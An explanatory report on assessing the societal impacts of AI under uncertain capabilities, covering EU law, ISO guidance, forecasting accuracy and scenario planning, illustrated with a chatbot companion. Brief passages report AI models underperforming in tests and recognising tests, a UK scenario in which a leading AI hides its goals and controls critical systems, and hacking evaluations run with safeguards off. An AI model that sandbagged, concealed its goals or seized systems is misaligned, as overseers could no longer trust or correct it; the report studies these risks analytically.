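# Anticipating the societal impacts of AI when its future capabilities are uncertain, and who should take part

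## What an AI impact assessment is and when it has to be made

An AI impact assessment is a structured attempt to identify a system's effects on people and society, judge them and decide what to do about them. A council that wants software to sort benefit claims might write one, or the company selling the software might. Similar, older practices include the environmental impact assessment for a new road and the privacy impact assessment for a new database.

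The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a guide to AI impact assessment, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). Its final draft defines the assessment as a "formal, documented process" in which an organisation considers impacts on individuals, groups and societies. Documentation matters because, without it, outsiders can't check what the assessors considered or left out.

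A harm is damage that has happened, and a risk is the chance of such damage, so an assessment made before launch deals almost entirely with risks. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses or regulates a system or feels its effects, including people who never use it. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) gives the examples of an academic whom students score on Rate My Professors and a musician whose songs Spotify ranks. ISO/IEC's definition is wider still, because it includes people who merely believe that a decision affects them. This is sensible, because otherwise the assessor would have to determine who is really affected before deciding whom to listen to.

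### The usual steps, for a chatbot companion

The running example here is a chatbot companion, an app that holds open-ended conversations, remembers earlier ones and offers company more than information. Several of the 2026 studies in later sections use the same case.

The company launching the companion would first describe the system. ISO/IEC's outline covers capabilities, purpose, data, models, languages and places of use, with separate entries for intended and unintended uses. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the developer did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour, including that of children and elderly people. An adult chatting in the evening is the companion's intended use, while a thirteen-year-old lying about her age to get an account is foreseeable misuse. The company can't leave her out of the assessment just because its terms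 of service forbid what she did.

The assessors next list the people the product could affect. Users are easy to identify, but the list also includes their partners, parents and friends, and the people they talk about, whose secrets the companion may store without their knowledge. For each group, the assessors look for harms and benefits, which ISO/IEC treat together, and rate how likely and how serious each harm would be. Someone with authority then decides whether to launch, change, restrict or drop the product. After launch, someone else monitors whether the assessment remains accurate.

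Many organisations keep the results in a risk register, a table with one line per risk. Here is an invented line for the companion:

| Risk | Who bears it | Likelihood | Severity | Measure | Owner | Look again when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lonely user comes to rely on the companion and withdraws from other people | Users who live alone; their friends and relatives | Medium, low confidence | High for a minority | Prompts towards human contact; a cap on session length | Head of product | Average daily use doubles, or the app gains a voice |

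Most of the cells in this line are guesses. Nobody has data on this product before launch, so "medium" is an opinion. The measure might work, or it might only irritate people. The line was included only because someone present thought of it.

People who know a technology well can still fail to think of its harms. In 2020 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, and Boyarskaya and colleagues read the statements in 35 of the accepted papers. Some authors counted only gains to companies or governments as benefits. Some looked for harm only in war or mass disaster, or put the responsibility on whichever engineers might later misuse the method. Boyarskaya and colleagues call these "failures of imagination", a phrase they take from Arthur C. Clarke. They report themes without counts, so we can't tell how common the failures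 were, but the researchers who wrote the statements understood their own methods about as well as anyone could.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A better list would still leave a problem of timing, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, and that they can rarely do both at once. Early on, people can change the technology but know too little about its consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

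*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes to social life. Today those effects are well known but hard to change. What people now call the Collingridge dilemma combines this early lack of information with the later lack of power to make changes. That power is lost through entrenchment, as other technologies and habits grow up around the first one and would have to change with it.

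Both halves apply to the companion. Before launch, the company can remove the long-term memory feature in an afternoon, but it has no users yet to show whether the feature makes people dependent. Two years after launch, it may have good evidence of dependence, but by then its subscription income may rely on the feature, and some users would grieve its removal.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this, because he believed that people choosing a new technology decide under ignorance, without a full list of the possible outcomes. He considered this worse than deciding under risk, where the possible outcomes are known and can be given probabilities. If he was right, the likelihood column of a risk register requires estimates that nobody can reliably make, and the risks missing from the register may matter more than the ones on it.

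His remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at small cost. Genus and Stirling point to related advice in his work, such as keeping several technical options open and favouring many small units over a few huge ones. For the companion, this might mean launching to a few thousand adults, with the memory feature off by default.

Croy objects, with good reason, that correctability costs money, because somebody has to pay for the monitoring, for the errors that slip through and for the repairs. Someone who can't predict a technology's effects can't predict those costs either. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a programme to monitor air pollution from cars, because neither the foresight nor the instruments existed. So the advice to buy correctability isn't enough on its own to decide how much to buy.

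Croy responds that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car was in a sense new in 1990, but people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908. Genus and Stirling find a similar idea in Collingridge himself, that knowledge about a class of similar decisions can help avoid big mistakes even when knowledge of the particular technology is missing. This seems right, and it is why an early assessment is worth writing. The makers of an AI companion can learn from social media, online games and telephone helplines, which it resembles in some ways. But they can't learn everything this way, so the assessment needs revisiting. For the same reason, some assessors test their decisions against several scenarios, or descriptions of possible futures, instead of one forecast.

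AI makes the dilemma worse for at least one reason. Unlike a car, a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks on instruction, can gain new uses after it has been assessed, sometimes without any change to the software. Boyarskaya and colleagues mention an early case involving much simpler tools. Developers built sentiment classifiers, programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative, to assess product reviews, and other people later used such classifiers to predict suicidal intent. A misreading that does little harm in a product review may lead to a death when the message comes from someone in danger, and no assessment of the review tool would have covered that risk.

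EU lawmakers have similarly had to catch up with a new use of AI. They adopted the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in June 2024. Two years later, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act's list of banned practices, citing the "deployment and widespread use" of systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026. It covers apps built for this purpose and also any system for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. A provider can therefore break the law by failing to prevent a use it never intended.

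The companion's use or its capabilities could change. Its users might start asking it about their medication, which requires no new code. Or the firm that supplies the underlying model might release a version that can make phone calls and spend money, while the register still describes the companion as a text chat.

### Who must assess, and who is only advised to

The AI Act makes one kind of impact assessment compulsory, the fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's text of *Article 27* places this duty on deployers, the organisations that use a system, and not on its developers. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, which here means those with uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess all of these systems except those used in critical infrastructure. Other private deployers must assess only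 systems used to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess or price risk in life and health insurance.

The deployer has to describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which categories of people the system is likely to affect, what specific risks of harm they face, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if one of those harms occurs, including how people can complain. The assessment covers most of the usual steps but does not rate the likelihood or severity of the risks. It deals with risks to people and groups, so harm to society at large, such as a slow loss of trust in public services, has no obvious place on the form.

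Article 27 would in most cases not apply to a private company selling AI companions to private customers. If a town council gave lonely pensioners a companion that could infer their mood from their voices, Article 27 probably would apply, because Annex III includes emotion recognition systems.

The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system and then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. The deployer may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases. It must update the information if, in its own judgment, something on the list has changed.

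None of this applies yet. Article 27 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), delayed it to 2 December 2027. A later date, 2 August 2028, is for AI in products such as medical devices, which Article 27 does not cover. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They also exempted systems put on the market before the new date, including copies sold later, unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Making the exemption depend on design is awkward when old systems are put to new uses. A lender could apparently use an old scoring tool on a new group of customers without an assessment, as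 long as it didn't redesign the tool.

Article 27 requires the deployer to name the categories of people at risk but not to consult them. The Omnibus rewrote two paragraphs of the article to reduce overlap with data protection assessments, but did not add a duty to consult. Consultation appears only in the preamble, whose recitals explain the law's aims without creating obligations. In the European Commission's text of *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

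The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, ENNHRI (2025), wanted more than this and called stakeholder engagement essential to these assessments. Its case rests partly on principle, but it also argues that bodies that know the affected people can supply expertise early, which could make the process cheaper. Deployers may need the help. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reported in *Assessing high risk AI fundamental rights risks* (2025) that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically.

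ISO/IEC 42005 applies more widely but has no legal force of its own. It is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, whatever its size, so the companion's maker could follow it. It recommends assessing a system throughout its life, from design to monitoring after launch. The final draft lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including changes in intended use, users, data, performance and surroundings, and advises doing this before making the change. It is vaguer about participation. It suggests putting someone in charge of liaising with parties who can contribute, and its examples are research and development, marketing and sales, security, legal staff and labour representatives. Affected outsiders could count as "other relevant interested parties", but an organisation could also read the clause as letting it consult no one outside. Makers of the most capable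 general-purpose models can also use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is discussed further under reassessment.

The companion's assessors can comply with every rule that applies to them and still not know what the system may become able to do, because the form describes only what it does today. They may also not know who will notice the harm if no one has to contact the daughter whose father has stopped calling her, or how long their assessment will stay valid once the supplier ships a new model or users find a new purpose for the old one.

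## How well AI capabilities have been forecast

The companion's assessors need at least a rough idea of what the underlying model will be able to do in a year or two. Many people have published forecasts about AI, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to check how accurate they were. Most of the checked forecasts about what AI would be able to do predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

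### Three scorings

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months arrived in six to 18 months.

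Todd also checked his own forecasts. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, he predicted that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark (fixed test set) of extremely hard maths problems. Most of the panel predicted a lower score. AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and reached 94% in September 2026, a level Todd had expected around 2030.

He blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also thought of gains as additions when they were closer to multiplications. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, steady progress of this kind takes it to 8% the next year, while someone who adds two points expects 6%. (The doubling has to stop before 100%, of course.)

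Todd chose which forecasts to look at, so a second scoring is useful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of these have now resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four results on AI: three benchmark scores and a gold-medal performance on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. This fits Todd's ranking, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

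A third group did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people made about a year ahead. They were an unusual group, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every job by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Months later, Todd forecast a lower score for a date a year further off, so the public evidence was apparently good enough for a better forecast than most people made.

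| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad (Forecasting Research Institute) | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 40% | 40.7% |
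| Cybench, a hacking benchmark, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 88% | 80.9% |

Some forecasts expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Company leaders' record also looks poor in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which counts only one of five settled headline predictions as correct. But that is a very small sample, and the site deliberately selects the most attention-grabbing predictions.

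### The simulated networks of 2026

Yearly scores can hide how suddenly an ability arrives. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability on simulated computer networks. One of these represents a small company, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the full 32-step attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The conditions were easy because nobody was defending the network and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model failed on a second network, which represented industrial equipment.

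A month later, a newer version of the model finished the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

AISI meanwhile built harder networks. The hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to design and build, and had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models in the title broke in without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said this had been expected in 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), so the forecast was wrong by perhaps only a few months.

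The test conditions limit what can be concluded from this result. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that protective software ran but no person or AI responded to the intrusion, and that a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. The result therefore does not establish that these models could take over a well-guarded bank. However, AISI calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", and the models might have done better with bigger budgets or a human guide.

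Part of the abruptness comes from counting only complete successes. On the April network, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never did. But Opus 4.6 got through 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, so counting steps gave some warning. Assessors should record partial progress where they can.

Some AI abilities appear suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, gives the example of adding large numbers. Models improved sharply at this once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

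### Four kinds of error

Moving every forecast forward by a year or two would correct only one kind of mistake.

Forecasters sometimes correctly predict what AI will be able to do but get the date wrong. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. Most forecasters on Todd's panel expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Planners can allow for such errors by using a range of dates and having safeguards ready for the earliest plausible one. If the companion's maker thinks the model will handle users' money in 2028, it should have a plan in case that happens next summer.

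Forecasters have misjudged the order in which AI capabilities would arrive. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an open maths problem of the Millennium Prize class, a set of famous problems with a million-dollar reward each, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked a slightly easier question, whether AI would solve one or substantially help solve one by 2040, and the median expert gave it 60%. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

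As late as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed maths that needs novel insight, along with useful housework, among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. AI did such maths within months. A forecaster who had expected abilities to arrive in the same order, only sooner, would still have been surprised. It is safer to estimate separately when each ability will arrive, without assuming that what people find hard will come late. For example, an AI companion might learn to manage a pension before it can reliably tell a dark joke from a cry for help.

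An assessor can predict a benchmark score correctly and still misjudge what the system will do for people, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Models may have seen the test questions during training or may find shortcuts in multiple-choice formats, and test tasks are tidier than real work. In one experiment they describe, experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19%. That evidence predates December 2025, and newer tools may well have reversed the slowdown, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to measure AI's effect on speed rather than rely on users' impressions.

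Researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A company that chose a model for its AI companion by benchmark scores and then gave it a friendly personality would therefore not see the increase in errors in those scores. It has to test the finished product, personality included, in long conversations with the kinds of people who will use it.

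Test scores can also understate what a model can do. Experiments have found models performing worse in tests than they can elsewhere, and models are increasingly able to tell a test from real use. A poor result is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something dangerous.

Epoch AI's forecasters did well on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about AI. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

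Adoption depends on more than capability, so better capability forecasts wouldn't have been enough to predict it. Bengio and colleagues report that programmers took up AI assistants within one to four years of their release, while medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. AI companions face few such barriers and already have tens of millions of users. To anticipate adoption, an assessor needs data on sales, hours of use and public attitudes. Epoch AI suspects that its forecasters did worse on questions about these topics partly because data were scarce.

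### What outside assessors can't see

Assessors outside the leading AI companies work from old information. Bengio and colleagues point out that these companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and that they withhold much of what they know about training data, safety problems and internal test results. For example, Shah reported that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too powerful for general release. An ordinary company therefore could not have tested it in April, though AISI could because it gets access to some models before launch.

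AISI could also test OpenAI's models with their safeguards off. Someone testing the public version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. A tester with a small budget will also underestimate what a richer user can get from the same model. AISI capped each attempt on its April network at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap.

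Inside knowledge may be one reason company leaders came closest in Todd's comparison, although they also want to impress investors. The companion's maker can at least ask its supplier which abilities the supplier expects to add during the contract, and whether its unreleased models already have them. The assessment should also record any refusal to answer.

### Whether to expect faster progress from now on

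Forecasters have good reason to predict faster AI progress. In both Todd's and the Forecasting Research Institute's scorings, most of the misses on AI capabilities were underestimates, going back to 2022. In the Institute's study, individual forecasters on average did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. Todd reports that his forecasts improved once he stopped expecting progress to return to its earlier pace.

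Even forecasts that extend past trends have sometimes been too slow. Bengio and colleagues extrapolated from METR's finding that the length of tasks AI could handle doubled every seven months, and thought AI might handle tasks of several hours by 2027. AI reached three-hour tasks in April 2026. Narayan explains the recent pace by saying that "AI is improving AI". If this is right, the trend should steepen further.

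But forecasters who err in one direction in one period may err in the other direction in the next. The Institute's forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed 0.01 million. People who have just learned to expect rapid progress also find it hard to notice when it slows. Bengio and colleagues think that shortages of data, energy or investment could slow AI before 2030, that AI-assisted research could speed it up, and that experts have little consensus on which will happen.

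The scores don't settle this disagreement, because accuracy over a year or two has so far been little help in judging who is right about the long run. The Institute found no correlation between its forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later.

According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, whose median date for human-level AI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who argued it would take several decades, disagreed less about future benchmark scores than about what those scores mean for real work. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about the 2030s, and even correct benchmark forecasts would not show which of them was right.

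For the next year or two, an assessor should start from the recent trend wherever someone has measured one, and allow for it to steepen. The forecasting record supports this approach, but not confident dates for later developments or for abilities that nobody measures, so forecasts of those should give a wide range.

### What to write down

For each ability that matters to the decision, the assessor should record what the system can do now, what they assume it will be able to do by a stated date, the evidence for that assumption, and the range of plausible alternatives. The record of current ability should include the model's version, the date of the test and whether the safeguards were on, since all of these affect the result. The future date should be one that follows from the decision, such as the end of the supplier's contract. The evidence can be a measured trend, a test, a supplier's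 statement or a guess, as long as the assessor says which.

Two invented entries for the companion might look like this:

| Ability | Now (December 2026) | Assumed by December 2027 | Evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending a user's money | The model can make purchases; the app gives it no access to payments | The app allows small purchases with the user's approval | Supplier's tests of the model; the company's own product plan | No access at all, or full control of a bank account by mid-2027 |
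| Noticing that a user is in distress | Misses 3 in 10 test conversations written by counsellors; released model, safeguards on | Misses 2 in 10 | A guess; nobody has tracked this over time | No improvement, or as good as a trained counsellor |

The first entry separates what the model can do from what the app permits, because the company controls only what the app permits. In the second entry, the company would be unwise to rely on the improvement when deciding whether to launch.

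## Assessing impacts across several capability scenarios

Some ranges in the record of the companion's abilities are very wide, such as the one for access to users' money, but the company still has to make one decision about the launch. Its assessors could assess the product in several possible futures and look for a decision that would be acceptable in most of them. If they assessed only a product at the middle of each range, the whole assessment would rest on a guess.

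Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend something similar to governments. Their review, which the research organisation RAND published in April, concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define mainly as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They trust the evidence that forecasts have moved earlier, but they put little weight on any particular date, because nobody can score predictions of an event that hasn't happened. They would use forecasts the way defence planners use contingencies. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed and checked it.)

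### Building a small set of scenarios

The assessors should start from the decision, which for the companion is how widely to launch and with what safeguards. They then list the uncertain factors and check whether a different outcome for each would change the decision. They can leave out the price of computer chips, for example, if the company would launch the same way at any likely price. How good the companion becomes at conversation, what it can do on a user's behalf and how attached people become to it would all affect the decision.

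The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes one way to build scenarios from factors. The office, which advises the UK government, made its first set in 2023 with over 70 experts. It chose five factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, giving 32 combinations. Checking each outcome against the others ruled out the combinations that made no sense and left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 update has six factors: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation.

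| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, a market slump, few job losses |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Downloadable models nearly catch up with the best; misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work; allies share safety standards |
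| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Heavy job losses; two US companies dominate |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race; the leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

An assessor would need to adapt these scenarios. The office left out any action by the UK government so that officials could test policies against them. It also warns that its six factors don't focus on social effects such as loneliness, which is the companion's main risk. The Department of Health and Social Care made its own version. It took advanced AI as a given, kept the last three scenarios, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about them. That choice was reasonable given how often forecasters have underestimated AI, but it left the department's plans untested against a slump.

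The companion's assessors might settle on three futures for late 2028. At least one should be uncomfortable, meaning that taking it seriously would require the company to give something up. Managers will probably think first of a future in which the AI becomes dangerously good, but they may be just as reluctant to discuss one in which the company runs out of money. In Slow Burn, many AI start-ups collapse in 2028.

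The assessors then run the same search for harms in each future, with the same questions, the same people and about the same amount of time. If they spend a morning on fast progress and ten minutes on slow progress, the longer list for fast progress may only reflect the extra effort. An invented result might look like this:

| Future | What has changed | Harms that the search adds |
|---|---|---|
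| Slow progress | The model has barely improved; investors have left | The app closes overnight and users lose a companion they relied on; a buyer acquires their stored secrets |
| Expected progress | The companion has a natural voice and can make small purchases | Users talk for longer each day and buy what it recommends |
| Fast progress | Many users find it better company than people, and it runs their errands | Users withdraw from friends and let it decide about money and medication |

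Some harms appear in every scenario. In Slow Burn, where AI has advanced least, many young people already depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance. In Take-Off, many prefer them to human friends. These passages are the writers' judgment and don't show that either will happen. But they are a good reason to ask whether dependence requires better AI at all, and people assessing an AI companion shouldn't treat dependence as a risk only if AI advances quickly.

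Next, the assessors ask in which of the three futures each proposed safeguard would fail. Storing less of what users say about other people helps in all three, because it leaves less for a buyer to acquire, a thief to steal or a persuasive companion to use. A cap on session length helps under slow and expected progress, but under fast progress a user may continue talking in a rival's app. A team that checks the app's purchases is useful only in futures where the app can make them.

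Sarma and colleagues draw the same distinction for public policy. They would start now on policies that are useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as building the expertise to test AI systems. Other policies make sense only on a certain timeline, and for these they want decision-makers to state which timeline they are assuming and revisit it as evidence comes in. The companion's maker could cut its data storage today and put the purchase team in the second group.

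### Choosing a launch plan

The same comparison works for the launch itself. Suppose the company can launch to everyone, launch in stages starting with a few thousand adults, or wait a year. The assessors estimate each plan's loss in each future, using points that combine harm to people with cost to the company. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Slow | Expected | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
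| Open launch | 2 | 10 | 60 | 44 |
| Staged launch | 6 | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| Holding back | 15 | 15 | 16 | 13 |

A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss of any listed plan in that future. Under fast progress, holding back is best, with a loss of 16, so open launch has a regret of 60 − 16 = 44 and staged launch 20 − 16 = 4. Under slow progress, open launch is best, with a loss of 2, so staged launch has a regret of 4 and holding back 13. Under expected progress, staged launch is best, and the other two plans have small regrets. The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is staged launch.

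This rule uses no probabilities. Someone willing to supply them could compare expected losses by multiplying each option's loss in each future by the probability of that future and adding up the results. If slow, expected and fast progress have probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, open launch has the lowest expected loss, at 1.4 + 2.8 + 1.2 = 5.4, compared with 6.84 for staged launch and about 15 for holding back. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, staged launch has the lowest expected loss, at 8.2, compared with 11 for open launch.

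Most of the difference comes from the chance of fast progress. If the other two futures keep their ratio from the first set of probabilities, staged launch becomes the better plan once fast progress is more than about 5% likely. The company would therefore need to know whether the chance is nearer 2% or 8%, and the forecasting record suggests it probably can't. This is a fair argument for using minimax regret here. Staged launch can turn out at most 4 points worse than the best plan on the list, while open launch can turn out up to 44 points worse.

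However, a plan's regret depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose someone adds a fourth plan, selling the companion only through clinics where counsellors review the conversations. It would lose 30 points under slow or expected progress but only 2 under fast progress. Its largest regret is 28, so the rule would never select it. But adding it lowers the smallest possible loss under fast progress from 16 to 2, which raises the largest regret of staged launch from 4 to 18 and that of holding back only from 13 to 14. Under the rule, the company should now hold back, although neither plan has changed. This is hard to defend as a way of choosing between the two.

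Dropping a future can also change the answer. Without fast progress, the largest regret is 2 for open launch and 4 for staged launch, so open launch is chosen. A manager who wants an open launch could therefore get that result by persuading colleagues that fast progress is too far-fetched to include, without disputing any of the numbers.

The assessors should therefore agree on the plans and futures before anyone scores them. They should then repeat the calculation with a plausible plan or future added or removed, and tell the decision-maker if the answer changes. In this example it does, so rather than just reporting that staged launch minimises regret, they should report that it is never far from the best of the three original plans, and that the case for open launch depends on fast progress being very unlikely.

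### Methods from defence, climate and water planning

Planners in other fields have long worked under what they call deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the probabilities and may not even know the range of outcomes. Some of their methods depend less on a hand-picked list of futures, and others don't require planners to settle everything at once.

Assumption-based planning starts from an existing plan. Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed it at RAND for the US Army, which had been projecting trends up to 30 years ahead (*Assumption-Based Planning*, 1993). The planners first list the plan's assumptions and pick out those whose failure would significantly change it. They then ask which of these could fail within the planning period, and how. For each vulnerable assumption, they define signposts, events or thresholds that show it is weakening. They also define shaping actions to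 try to control whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the difference between shaping and hedging with an unreliable car and a dinner date. Repairing the car is shaping, and joining a breakdown service is hedging. The AI companion's launch plan might assume that the supplier will keep the current model available, which matters because a new model could change the companion's personality and upset users. A signpost would be the supplier announcing a retirement date. The company could shape the outcome by negotiating a long notice period, and hedge by testing a replacement model now.

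This method requires assessors to notice what they take for granted. Dewar imagines American officers in 1940 dismissing a colleague's suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air. He recommends showing the list of assumptions to someone with a different perspective, who may immediately see what is missing. The method also produces relevant scenarios, because each one begins with the failure of something the plan depends on.

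The evidence that the method works comes mostly from its developers. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers at least one or two hidden assumptions. In late 2000, for example, a manufacturer's planners realised they had assumed the economic boom would continue, and the market fell before they had finished thinking about a downturn. Dewar and colleagues concede that following a single plan over time can't prove a method's worth without a competing plan for comparison.

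In robust decision-making, people propose a strategy that might do well in many futures, and a computer searches for futures in which it fails. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the long term will bring. Their main example is sustainable development. According to Lempert and Popper, the method grew out of work in the early 1990s on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to markets.

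*Adapt or Perish*, a 2013 review of planning methods, describes how analysts run a candidate policy through many simulated futures and identify the combinations of conditions that make it miss its goals. They add hedges against those conditions, repeat the process for other policies, and then compare how all of them would do as the bad conditions become more or less probable. Analysts consider probability only in this last step, much as in the 5% calculation for the companion.

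The companion's assessors could simulate how many people join, how long they talk each day, what share become dependent and how soon the company notices. They might find that staged launch fails mainly when dependence takes longer to appear than the first stage lasts, in which case they should lengthen that stage. But for a new kind of product, the equations connecting hours of conversation to harm would be largely guesswork. Running the model thousands of times with different numbers wouldn't correct those equations or reveal harms that the model leaves out.

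Adaptive pathways let planners spread a decision over time. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) advises planners to form a long-term vision, commit to short-term actions and set up a framework for choosing later ones. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) explains that any measure may stop meeting its goals as conditions change, a point it calls an adaptation tipping point. Planners often draw the options as a metro map, where each line is a measure and the stations are points where they can switch to another. They also choose which signals should prompt them to switch measures or reconsider the plan.

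For the companion, a session cap might work until users start switching between several apps. The company could then move to regular calls from human staff, but recruiting and training them might take six months, so it would need to start before the cap failed. Some changes, like adding the memory feature, are hard to reverse. The assessor therefore has to estimate when each measure will stop working, how long its replacement will take to prepare, and which later options the measure would rule out.

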